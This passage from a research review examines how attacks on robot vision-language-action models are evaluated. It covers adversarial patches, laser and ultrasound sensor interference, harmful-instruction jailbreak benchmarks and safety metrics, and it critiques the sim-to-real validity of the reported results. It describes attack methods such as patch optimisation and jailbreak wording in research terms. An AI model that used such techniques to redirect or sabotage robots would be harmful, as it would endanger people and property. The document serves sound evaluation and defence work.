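The recorded scores are weak evidence that a higher score means more failures. In Ye and colleagues' single scene, the offline patches that fitted the recording best were the ones that failed in rollouts. For the five BridgeData V2 patches of Wang, Han and colleagues, the rank correlation between NAD and the average failure rate works out at 0.5, which could easily be chance with only five patches.

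*PASA-KV* (October 2026) appears to be the only manipulation study that reports its own correlation between open-loop scores and closed-loop results. Wu, Huang and colleagues (not the team that removed patches partway through rollouts) attacked the world-action model FastWAM. They measured how far each patch moved the model's actions on ten matched observations and compared this with success in rollouts. Over six patches, the correlation was −0.956, so larger action changes went with lower success. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.714, and the action change put three of the 15 possible pairs of patches in the wrong order. A score can produce this pattern if it separates strong patches from weak ones but orders similar patches poorly. With six patches, chance remains a plausible explanation for a rank correlation smaller than about 0.89 in magnitude.

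A larger comparison used 30 patches, each optimised against a different layer of the model. The open-loop score and the closed-loop result had a correlation of −0.912 and a rank correlation of −0.880. This is strong evidence that even ten observations are enough to rank patches on this model. Scores taken from inside the model were much weaker predictors. The attack disturbs keys and values, two kinds of internal image data that the model uses to generate actions. The size of the disturbance had a rank correlation with attack strength of only 0.316 for keys and 0.528 for values.

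Wu and colleagues also used a score to choose which layers to attack before running any rollouts. For each layer, they briefly optimised a patch and measured how much it changed the image information reaching the action part of the model. The final patch, optimised against the layers that scored highest, left FastWAM with a success rate of 1.5%. When they chose the same number of layers by the size of the internal disturbance instead, and used the same amount of optimisation, the success rate was 47.5%. They describe their score as a ranking signal and don't use it to estimate how many tasks will fail.

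The ranking applies to patches on one model. The same method for constructing patches cut FastWAM's success from 92.4% to zero but left LingBot-VA at 87.2% and another world-action model, Cosmos Policy, at 89.2%. The correlations for FastWAM can't show whether those two models kept succeeding because their actions barely changed or because they recovered from the changes.

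## When is a failed task an unsafe execution?

The closed-loop results so far are mostly counts of completed and failed tasks. An execution is unsafe if the robot breaks a stated safety condition, such as a limit on contact force, whether or not it completes the task.

Suppose a robot should put a bowl on a plate, and a glass bottle that the arm must not touch stands nearby.

| What happens | Task | Safety condition |
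|---|---|---|
| The arm stops halfway and stays there | Failed | Kept |
| The gripper closes beside the bowl, and the arm reaches the plate empty | Failed | Kept |
| The arm knocks the bottle over and never gets to the bowl | Failed | Broken |
| The arm knocks the bottle over and then puts the bowl on the plate | Completed | Broken |

LIBERO would give the three failures the same score and count the last rollout as a success. If the clean policy always knocked the bottle over before succeeding, and an attack always made the arm stop before hitting it, the attack would raise the failure rate from 0% to 100% and cut the collision rate from 100% to 0%.

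Whether stopping is safe depends on the safety condition. During surgery, a sensible condition might include a time limit, which a frozen arm would break. But *ANNIE* rightly criticises studies that treat any malfunction as a safety hazard. In the patch-removal experiment, for instance, every failed continuation was a timeout, which is evidence of task failure but not of harm.

### What a simulator can log

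A simulator already computes positions and contacts at every step. Researchers can save them and set a limit for each quantity:

| Quantity | A rollout is unsafe if | Possible cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a forbidden object | Any contact occurs | Steps in contact |
| Contact force | The force exceeds a limit | Total force above the limit |
| Speed of the hand or a held object | The speed exceeds a limit | Time above the limit |
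| Distance to a person or obstacle | The distance falls below a minimum | Time spent too close |
| Dropped objects | An object falls outside its goal area | Number of drops |
| Time in a forbidden region | The hand enters the region | Time inside it |

The violation rate is the share of rollouts that break the limit at any step. A cumulative cost adds up a cost cₜ for every step, so it also reflects how long or how often the robot broke the limit:

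C = Σ cₜ

A researcher can also score only the worst moment. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measure the depth of a violation as

depth = min( 1, (peak − limit) / (severe level − limit) )

and set it to zero if the peak stays within the limit. For contact force, their limit is 200 newtons (N) and their severe level is 400 N. These three invented rollouts show how much the choice of score matters:

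| Rollout | Unsafe? | Steps above 200 N | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses on a cabinet with 210 N for 40 steps | Yes | 40 | 0.05 |
| Hits the cabinet once with 500 N | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Presses on the cabinet with 190 N for 100 steps | No | 0 | 0 |

The violation rate counts the long press at 210 N and the single blow equally. The press is 40 times as bad as the blow by step count, but only one-twentieth as bad by depth score.

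The choice of force limit can determine whether an attack appears to have an effect. Suppose four clean rollouts have peak forces of 80, 150, 190 and 220 N, and four attacked ones have 90, 210, 230 and 240 N. With a limit of 200 N, the attack raises the violation rate from 25% to 75%. With a limit of 100 N, both rates are 75%, and with a limit of 250 N, both are zero. Publishing the peak forces would let readers try other limits.

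### Unsafe rollouts without obstacles or attackers

Fan and colleagues applied such limits to rollouts from 18 policies on unchanged LIBERO tasks, without attacks, using 200 rollouts per policy and suite. A rollout was unsafe if the robot exceeded the force limit, moved another object by more than 5 mm, tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees, or touched itself with its own arm. They also set limits for joint torque and for objects slipping in the grip, but no LIBERO rollout broke these. A limit didn't apply if the task required the robot to break it, so the tilt limit didn't apply when the robot had to put a wine bottle in a rack.

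| Policy | Task completed | No violation | Completed with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| π0 | 93.9% | 77.5% | 19.2% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8% | 80.1% | 18.1% |

OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 were equally safe by this measure, although their success rates differed by up to 27 points. π0.5 broke a limit in 22.4% of rollouts, and almost all of those counted as successes, so counting only failed rollouts would miss almost all of its violations.

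Failed rollouts are still more likely to be unsafe than successful ones. Across 18,000 rollouts from LIBERO and the kitchen simulator RoboCasa-365, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. Because successes were much more common, about two thirds of the unsafe rollouts ended in success.

A policy can look safe by doing nothing, so Fan and colleagues checked whether the robot touched its surroundings during safe failures. In most combinations of policy and suite, it touched something in every safe failure. The largest share of safe failures without contact was 7.2%. An attack that freezes the arm could make this share much larger, so attack studies would need the same check.

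The choice of limits changed the results considerably. On average, 21.9% of LIBERO rollouts were unsafe with the original limits, 39.1% when Fan and colleagues lowered the force limit to 100 N, and 13.0% when they raised it to 500 N. They describe the ranking of policies as stable under moderate changes, but a third of the comparisons behind this claim involve limits that changed no result. With the 500 N limit, the safest policy changed in all five suites they tested.

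A score that counts unsafe steps would give a nudged bowl far more weight than a hard blow, because such a score weights violations by how long they last. The typical force violation on LIBERO lasted a single step, while an object that the robot had pushed aside stayed out of place for a median of 42 steps.

Some tasks also have a high violation rate whatever the policy. In one LIBERO-Goal task, even the policy with the lowest violation rate broke a limit in 89.5% of its successes. An attack that made the arm miss the object early in this task might well reduce the task's violation rate, which could hide an increase in other tasks when the rates are averaged across the suite.

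### SafeLIBERO and AEGIS

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks at two levels of difficulty. At Level I, an everyday object stands near the target, and at Level II, it blocks the arm's path. Each task has 50 episodes per level, for a total of 1,600. Any collision makes an episode unsafe but doesn't end it. The suite includes no deliberate attacks.

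The same team built AEGIS, a layer that corrects a policy's actions before the arm executes them. A vision-language model picks out the most critical obstacle, and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS then draws an ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's hand. If h is the gap between them, AEGIS chooses the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −10h

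A gap of 10 cm may therefore shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and a gap of 1 cm by at most 10 cm per second. These are the results for π0.5 with and without AEGIS:

| Suite | No collision, π0.5 | Task completed, π0.5 | No collision, AEGIS | Task completed, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 59.3% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Object | 18.0% | 57.5% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 60.0% | 76.5% | 82.8% |
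| Long | 16.5% | 54.3% | 59.8% | 46.3% |
| Mean | 17.1% | 57.8% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

In three suites, the policy had fewer collisions and completed more tasks with AEGIS. Hu and colleagues explain that the unprotected policy often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the policy needed. On the Long suite, AEGIS also prevented many collisions, but the policy completed fewer tasks. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle could move the arm into unfamiliar states, such as positions higher above the table than in the training data, from which the policy didn't recover. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) adds that each Long task has two sub-goals, both of which require AEGIS to intervene. A policy can therefore behave more safely and still fail more often, in practice as well as in the bottle example.

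Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The remaining collisions happened because of errors in identifying or locating the obstacle, and sometimes because other parts of the arm, which AEGIS doesn't protect, hit something. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes the obstacle positions from the simulator so that perception errors don't affect its comparison of control methods.

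The table doesn't show how often an episode was both successful and free of collisions, but the averages for π0.5 without AEGIS imply that at least 40.7% of episodes included both a collision and a completed task. With AEGIS, the average safe-success rate across the four suites could be anywhere from 36.4% to 65.5%. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) avoids this problem by using the safe-success rate as its main score on SafeLIBERO. It also adds a third level, in which obstacles move for 1.5 seconds.

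SafeLIBERO would be poorly suited to measuring extra collisions caused by an attack on π0.5, because that policy already collides in 83% of episodes without an attack. A researcher would need a safer policy, or a measure such as contact force that can still increase.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generates a wider range of hazardous scenes and tests whether the policy recognises hazards. According to Fan and colleagues, its definition of success includes safety, so its success rates aren't comparable with LIBERO's. It is another hazard suite, not a test of attacks.

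### SafeVLA's cost budget

SafeVLA, despite the similar name, is a training method and not part of SafeVLA-Bench. As *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes it, SafeVLA trains a policy to collect as much task reward as possible while keeping the expected cost of each safety condition j within a budget dⱼ:

E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ dⱼ

A discount factor γ below 1 gives later costs less weight. The costs come from hazards in Safety-CHORES, a purpose-built environment, and no attacker alters the policy's input.

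An expected cost can hide rare but serious events. If γ is 1, a policy with a cost of 1 in every rollout meets a budget of 1, and so does a policy with no cost in 99 out of 100 rollouts and a cost of 100 in the other one. The first might brush against a cupboard each time, while the second might occasionally sweep everything off the table. Reporting the violation rate and the worst rollout alongside the mean would distinguish them.

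*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalties on expected cumulative cost often fail to prevent some violations or make the policy too cautious. Its alternative learns which states are safe and switches to recovery near unsafe ones. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method reduced cumulative cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 points. A lower cumulative cost could come from fewer unsafe rollouts or from shorter violations, so the 57% reduction doesn't show how many rollouts became safe.

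### Severity levels under attack

ANNIEBench, the benchmark in *ANNIE*, does include deliberate attacks on camera images. It has nine simulated scenarios, divided equally among three levels of severity. The levels draw on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people:

- **Critical:** the robot brings a dangerous tool, such as a knife, too close to a person.
- **Dangerous:** the hand or an object moves too fast near a person, or the robot releases an object too early.
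- **Risky:** the robot touches something it should not, with no person in its immediate working area.

Here ASR is the share of test sequences that break the scenario's safety rule. A separate score gives the change in task success. The researchers attacked two small policies, ACT and Baku, and ran 20 test sequences per scenario. The two scores can differ widely:

| Policy and scenario | Level | Safety rule broken (ASR) | Task success lost |
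|---|---|---|---|
| Baku, put apple on plate | Dangerous | 70% | 20% |
| ACT, place cup on plate | Dangerous | 20% | 100% |
| ACT, cut apple with knife | Critical | 50% | 40% |
| ACT, put sponge in sink | Risky | 100% | 100% |

The attack on ACT ruined the cup task completely but usually broke no safety rule, whereas the attack on Baku had little effect on success in the apple task but usually broke the safety rule. Ranking the two attacks by failure rate would therefore wrongly make the attack on ACT look more dangerous.

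The results table doesn't include violation rates without an attack, so some of the violations might have happened anyway. In a separate comparison, perturbations in random directions had an attack success rate of 10%, against 50% for the full attack, which suggests the targeting mattered there. The averages in *ANNIE* are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives 52%, 67% and 50% for critical, dangerous and risky scenarios, but the individual results average 72%, 52% and 50%.

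Papers that use ISO/TS 15066 also differ in how they score safety. ANNIEBench takes its distance and speed limits from the standard, while Fan and colleagues use it to justify their force limit. A policy could easily meet one paper's limits and break the other's.

### Longer rollouts and more violations

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested altered instructions on six VLAs in LIBERO. They trained three separate attackers, one to cause failure, one to lengthen the rollout and one to increase constraint violations. They tested each attacker in 15 rollouts for each policy and suite.

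Task success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%, the average number of actions rose from 184 to 282, and constraint violations rose by 33%. These figures come from different attackers, so they don't show that the same rollouts failed, ran longer and became less safe. Failures may also account for some of the extra actions, because a robot that doesn't finish its task keeps acting until the step limit.

The violation count includes collisions, excessive force, joint-limit violations and abnormally large actions. These are the averages per rollout:

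| Suite | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 601 | 638 |
| Object | 685 | 680 |
| Goal | 272 | 704 |
| Long | 913 | 1,269 |
| Mean | 618 | 823 |

A clean rollout has about 618 violations in 184 actions, or more than three per action. The count probably includes many minor events, so it is unclear how much harm another 205 would do. The count also grows with the length of the rollout. If an attack doubled both the length and the violations, the robot would be behaving as before, only for longer. Violations per step, or the share of rollouts with a serious violation, would avoid this problem.

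Almost all of the increase came from Goal and Long. On Spatial, violations for the VLA InternVLA-M1 fell from 476 to 130 under the attack meant to increase them. Wu and colleagues suggest that an altered instruction can lead to safer or more efficient behaviour. Another possibility is that the arm never reached the objects it would normally touch.

### Harmful instructions on a single image

Attackers can also ask for harm openly. *RoboJailBench* (2026) lists 18 categories of harmful consequences, derived from Asimov's laws, robot-safety standards and reports of real accidents. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes another benchmark, AGENTSAFE, which tests whether hostile wording can lead a robot's vision-language model to hazardous actions.

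In the simplest version of such a test, a researcher gives the model one image and a harmful instruction. If the model refuses in words, the test shows only that it rejected this request in this scene, and a different wording might still work. Many VLAs output only motions, so they can't refuse in words. If such a policy outputs no movement, it may have failed to interpret an unfamiliar instruction rather than detected the harm.

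A first action that looks harmful is also ambiguous. Suppose the instruction is to push a knife towards a person and the hand starts moving towards the knife. The same movement could begin a harmless task, such as putting the knife away. The robot would still have to grasp the knife, hold it and move it towards the person, and a policy that wasn't trained on knives may fail at the grasp. Only execution can show whether the robot can complete the harmful act.

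In *JailWAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both open-loop and closed-loop tests on world-action models. They first had the model predict a series of actions without executing them, drew the resulting path, and used a trained classifier to judge whether it looked unsafe. They then ran the suspicious cases in a simulator, and people reviewed the outcomes.

Liu and colleagues also ran all 100 candidate instructions in the simulator and found that 23 were unsafe. The open-loop screening had selected 21 instructions, of which 17 proved unsafe, giving four false alarms and six misses. It cut the total time from 9.15 hours to 3.66. The researchers attribute the misses mainly to rollouts that looked safe in the initial prediction but became unsafe as the model responded to new observations. The screening therefore found dangerous instructions quickly, but an instruction it passed could still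 be unsafe.

Their definition of attack success combines two outcomes. "Motion failure" includes an arm that gets stuck or repeats the same movement, while "catastrophic risk" includes collisions and erratic swings. In the simulator RoboTwin, the attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.2% on LingBot-VA, compared with 1.6% for ordinary instructions. On LIBERO, the same attack instructions had an ASR of 46.5% on Cosmos Policy and 5.0% on π0.5, but all of these successes were motion failures, so the ASR was zero when counting only catastrophic risk.

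The controls don't isolate the effect of harmful content either. One added random characters to the normal instruction and another placed it inside a standard jailbreak text, so both still contained the original task, whereas the harmful instructions described dangerous movements instead. An equally unfamiliar but harmless request, such as drawing a slow circle in the air, would show how often the models get stuck because they don't know the task.

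### What rigid simulated scenes leave out

Logged forces are partly an artefact of the simulation software. Fan and colleagues point out that MuJoCo, the physics engine they used, resolves contact only once per simulation step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. This matters particularly for their results because the typical force violation on LIBERO lasted only one step.

Objects in these scenes usually don't break or spill either. A glass that falls off the table only changes position, and a 15-degree tilt serves as a proxy for spilled water. A few simulators model damage directly. In OopsieVerse (Fan et al.), every object has a health score from 0 to 100, and a safe completion requires every score to stay above 95. But researchers set the damage parameters for each object by hand, so the scores depend on those choices as well as on what the robot does.

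The standard LIBERO scenes contain no people, so a 200 N force against a cupboard is weak evidence about injury. Even if a simulated scene includes a person, a fixed figure won't step back from a knife or reach across the arm's path. *LIBERO-Safety* lists unpredictable human behaviour and hardware latency as limits of its simulation. Latency matters because a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels another 10 cm if it stops 0.2 seconds late.

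The simulator's collision rules can also change how safety relates to success. *Successful but Unsafe* (October 2026) used VLN-SAFE, a benchmark without attacks, to test robots that follow directions through a building. Some simulators let a robot slide along an obstacle after hitting it. A method that prevented most collision steps raised the success rate when sliding was off. When sliding was on, the method didn't lower the success rate, but it made more of the successful trips collision-free. A study that measured only success with sliding on could therefore have missed the improvement in safety.

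## Do simulated results hold on a physical robot?

Simulated results don't always hold on a physical robot. One reason is that a simulated rollout can contain an attack that couldn't exist in front of a real camera. The simulator computes how the arm and the objects move, but in many attack studies the researchers add the patch to the camera image after it is rendered. The patch therefore doesn't behave like an object in the room, even though the test is closed-loop.

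### Pasted, rendered and printed patches

A researcher can paste a patch over the same pixels of every image, place it in the simulated scene as a textured object, or print it and film it with a real camera.

| | Pasted at fixed pixels | Rendered in the scene | Printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Size and shape never change | Both depend on the camera's position | Both depend on the camera's position |
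| Lighting | No effect | Simulated light and shadow | Real light, shadow and glare |
| Arm moves in front | The patch covers the arm | The arm covers the patch | The arm covers the patch |
| Colours | Exactly as optimised | Altered by the renderer | Altered by printer and camera |
| Wrist camera | The patch travels with the hand | The patch enters and leaves the view | The patch enters and leaves the view |

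Pasting a patch into the camera image is least misleading for a fixed camera and a patch on a wall, because the distance and angle between them stay the same throughout the rollout. A wrist camera moves with the hand, so a real patch would look three times as wide after the camera moved from 60 cm away to 20 cm away. But a pasted patch keeps the same size and position in the image.

Lighting can change a patch's pixel values by far more than the limits used for whole-image attacks. If a shadow halves the light on the patch, a pixel value of 0.8 drops to about 0.4 unless the camera compensates. The effect of the arm is harder to predict. A patch pasted onto the camera image might cause extra failures by hiding the gripper, which a printed patch on the wall behind it could never do. The arm can also block the camera's view of a printed patch at the moment when the attack depends on it.

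Many policies also use a second camera on the wrist. One sheet of paper on a wall will rarely be in both views, so the policy often gets one image without the patch. The patch-removal experiment of Wu and colleagues put the patch in both views, which is a stronger attack than a single printed patch would usually be. The *TAPDreamer* patch worked only in one corner of the image, so whether a printed version works might depend on where the camera is.

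An attack that alters the whole image cannot be carried out with a printed object, so the attacker would need access to the camera feed or some way of interfering with the camera.

### Eight successes in fifteen trials

Ye and colleagues tested printed patches on an SO-101, a small robot arm. The user told the arm to pick up a toy bee, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the policy picked up the bee in all 15 trials when asked for it, and the watch in 93.3% of trials when asked for that. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the policy could do both tasks.

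The patches were corrected for perspective, colour changes caused by printing and filming, and variations in brightness and image noise. These corrections don't account for an arm passing in front of the patch. Both patches hung in the same place on the wall.

| Patch | Arm picked up the watch | ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared with execution feedback (TRACO) | 8 of 15 | 53.3% | 30–75% |
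| Prepared offline | 4 of 15 | 26.7% | 11–52% |

The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a proportion that works reasonably well with few trials. The two intervals overlap widely. If the patches were equally effective, a gap of four or more successes in either direction would occur about 26% of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference between 53% and 27% would require roughly 50 trials per patch.

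The trial gives better evidence that a printed patch can redirect the arm at all. The policy picked up the bee in all 15 clean trials, so eight pickups of the watch are very unlikely to be ordinary mistakes. Testing a printed patch with random content would have shown whether any unfamiliar picture on the wall can have the same effect.

These rates are close to the simulated rates for patch attacks on the GR00T policy (50.8% with feedback and 36.0% offline), but the robot, task and training differed, so the match may be a coincidence. By contrast, in the UR10e trials of Wang, Han and colleagues, the patch caused far fewer failures on the real arm than in simulation.

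### Lasers, projectors and ultrasound

*Phantom Menace*, a paper by Lu, Chen and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, tests eight attacks that interfere with a robot's sensors. Six affect the camera, for instance by dazzling it with a laser or blurring its image with ultrasound. The other two affect a microphone that receives the user's spoken instruction.

To model the attacks, the researchers recorded the patterns that some attacks produce in real sensors and took other patterns from earlier studies. They added these patterns or distortions to LIBERO's images at three strengths and tested four VLAs. For voice attacks, they replaced the instruction with "None" or added words telling the robot not to move.

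They then used settings they had found in simulation to attack a real Franka Panda arm, which had a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They had fine-tuned each VLA on one hour of demonstrations of a single task, picking up and placing a block. The table compares success rates for two of the four VLAs. The simulated rates are averages over the four LIBERO suites, with the camera attacks at their highest strength.

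| Attack | π0, simulated | π0, real | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10/10 | 97% | 8/10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0/10 | 48% | 0/10 |
| Light projection | 91% | 1/10 | 93% | 1/10 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 93% | 6/10 | 96% | 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 76% | 0/10 | 66% | 0/10 |
| Laser colour strips | 76% | 3/10 | 83% | 0/10 |
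| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1/10 | 45% | 0/10 |
| Instruction blocked | 18% | 0/10 | 62% | 7/10 |
| Instruction added | 78% | 9/10 | 2% | 0/10 |

Lu, Chen and colleagues describe a "strong alignment" between the physical and simulated conclusions. That description fits the voice attacks but not the camera attacks. Across all four VLAs, the simulated success rate under the strongest camera attacks averages 59%, while the real arm completed 12 of 240 attempts (5%). The small number of trials, ten per condition, can't explain this gap. For π0 under light projection, the 95% interval for the real success rate runs from about 2% to 40%, but the lowest simulated rate in any suite was 77%.

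The voice results probably agree better because a changed instruction is the same text in simulation and on the physical robot. A camera attack also depends on how the real camera responds to the light or interference, and adding a recorded pattern to a simulated image only approximates this response. The policies also differed. A policy trained on an hour of demonstrations in one room might fail after almost any visual change, and the hardware results include no harmless change, such as switching on a lamp, for comparison.

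The paper attributes the resistance that π0 and its variant π0-fast showed in simulation to their use of several cameras. On the real arm, which also had two cameras, π0 completed at most one attempt in ten under four of the six camera attacks, and π0-fast completed none under any of them. A second camera therefore isn't enough protection by itself.

The same caution applies to defences. Training on attacked images raised OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-Spatial under medium ultrasound blur from 0.2% to 56.8%, but this was measured against a simulated version of the attack.

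### How well do simulators predict clean results?

Researchers were asking whether simulated success predicts real success before these attacks appeared. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. (The SimplerEnv tests of TRACO used it.) They compared simulated and real success in about 1,500 rollouts of policies trained on real data, including RT-1, RT-1-X and Octo, and found a strong correlation.

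The researchers put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and took some object textures from photographs, but they didn't try to reproduce every detail of the real scenes. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they replayed recorded actions and adjusted the controller until the simulated path nearly matched the real path.

Li, Hsu and colleagues wanted to rank policies correctly rather than predict exact success rates. Ordinary rank correlation treats all ranking mistakes alike, so they proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, the researcher finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest gap in real success rate between the policy and any of these. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies.

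Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 78% and 30%. If the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or 1.3 percentage points. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is (0 + 48 + 48)/3, or 32 points. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second mistake would seriously mislead anyone choosing a policy.

SIMPLER also reflected how sensitive the real policies were to some changes in the scene. Testing with these changes is closer to an attack than a clean run is, but nobody had optimised the changes to make the policies fail.

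Newer policies and simulators give mixed results. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that simulated and real success were still poorly correlated for leading general-purpose policies, but it reports a strong correlation for its own scenes, which it reconstructs from short videos. *SimFoundry* (2026) found that most policies did poorly in PolaRiS and that its own simulated success rates were much closer to the real ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks, and *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 for soft objects. Each of these high correlations comes from the group that built the simulator.

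A high correlation can also hide a large difference in the rates themselves. These are the results from *SimFoundry* for stacking dishware:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.883 and the MMRV is zero, the best possible value. But with only three policies, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. π0 also never failed on the real robot but failed about two thirds of the time in simulation. The gap is smaller in *GSWorld* (2025), where π0 averaged 55.0% on the real robot and 43.5% in simulation.

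When testing an attack, success rates matter as much as the ranking. If a policy already fails two thirds of simulated rollouts without a patch, adding a patch can cause new failures only in the remaining third, however harmful it would be on the real robot.

### World models in place of a simulator

Some researchers now replace the physics simulator with a world model, a video model that predicts what the cameras will see after an action. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy one real starting image. The policy outputs an action chunk, the world model generates the next camera views and the robot's new joint positions, and the policy uses these to choose its next actions. This is a closed-loop test in which every image after the first is generated.

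Across three policies and four tasks, success rates in the *ProWorld* world model had a correlation of 0.95 with those on the real robot. The correlations for two other world models were 0.33 and 0.67. The real rates come from 200 rollouts, or about 17 for each combination of policy and task, so each rate is imprecise. The world model also needs training data from the robot it is meant to replace in testing.

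World models can turn a failure into a success, for example by showing a lifted object after the gripper has missed it. Wang, Yan and colleagues reduced this problem by adding simulated failures to the training data. The line they fitted to the final results is

generated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

On this line, a policy that never succeeds on the real robot would still score about 11% in simulation. If the line also held under attack, a drop from 90% to zero on the real robot would appear in simulation as a drop from 84% to 11%, so the attack would seem weaker than it was. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly higher scores in its world model than in reality, and strong correlations between the two on four tasks.

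Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Hydra-0*, report a correlation of 0.96, but from a different kind of test. They took the arm's recorded motion from 300 finished rollouts and used their model to generate videos of how that motion would affect the scene. A person who didn't know which policy was involved then judged whether the task had succeeded. The policy never received the generated images, so the researchers rightly call this an open-loop evaluation.

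The reference rates came from *RoboLab* (2026), which is a simulator, so the 0.96 measures agreement between a world model and a simulator. The evidence from a real robot is a few cloth-folding examples in which the generated videos preserved the difference between success and failure. To use this method on an attack, a researcher would need to know beforehand how the arm moves under attack, and only a closed-loop test can provide that.

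### Why clean agreement isn't enough

*Phantom Menace* shows that a simulator can closely match a physical robot on clean runs but not under attack. π0 succeeded in 94% of clean simulated rollouts and all ten clean real ones. Under light projection, it succeeded in 91% of simulated rollouts and 10% of real ones.

An optimised patch can depend on fine detail that a world model's generated video doesn't preserve. When *ProWorld* reconstructed one camera view from the others, it got the broad layout right, but small details could differ. If a patch were part of the starting image, its pattern might blur or change over the following frames, and the attack could weaken in the world model but still work on the real robot. A researcher could paste the original patch onto every generated frame, but that would bring back the problems of viewpoint and occlusion.

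An attack can also drive the arm into states that are rare in the world model's training data. The simulated failures in *ProWorld* are missed grasps, which the researchers made by shifting the arm slightly during successful attempts. A model trained on these failures may not correctly predict what happens when a patch pushes the hand into the table.

To validate a simulator for attacks, researchers would have to run the same policy and task in simulation and on the physical robot, with no patch, a random patch and the optimised patch. They could then check whether the patches reduce the success rate by similar amounts in both, which clean runs alone can't show.

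### Why researchers avoid hardware, and what a safe trial needs

Researchers who stay in simulation usually do so because physical trials take more time and labor. Someone has to put the objects back after every rollout, and a robot completes far fewer attempts per day than a computer cluster can simulate. Physical trials are also hard to repeat exactly, because a person would have to recreate every half-finished task by hand.

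An attack trial can also cause damage. Lu, Chen and colleagues saw the real arm release objects from its gripper mid-task, collide with its surroundings, and move erratically. Safety measures can't depend on the policy, because the researcher is deliberately making it unreliable.

Force and motion limits belong in the controller, between the policy and the motors. They should restrict the hand's speed, its contact force and the region it can enter, whatever the policy outputs. They also shouldn't rely on the attacked camera, since a laser that blinds it could disable an obstacle detector that uses the same images.

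**Supervision** means a person watches every rollout from outside the arm's reach. The speed limit determines how much this helps, because the arm keeps moving while the person reacts.

An independent stop must work even if the computer running the policy has crashed. It should also hold the arm in place, because an arm without brakes can fall when the motors lose power. For electromagnetic attacks, researchers should test the stop with the interference switched on, in case the interference affects more than the camera. Tests with lasers also need precautions to protect people's eyes.

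Safety protections on a physical robot also affect the results. If a force limit ends a rollout, the task has failed, but nobody knows whether the policy would have recovered. Researchers should therefore use the same limits in clean and attacked trials and report emergency stops separately from ordinary failures.
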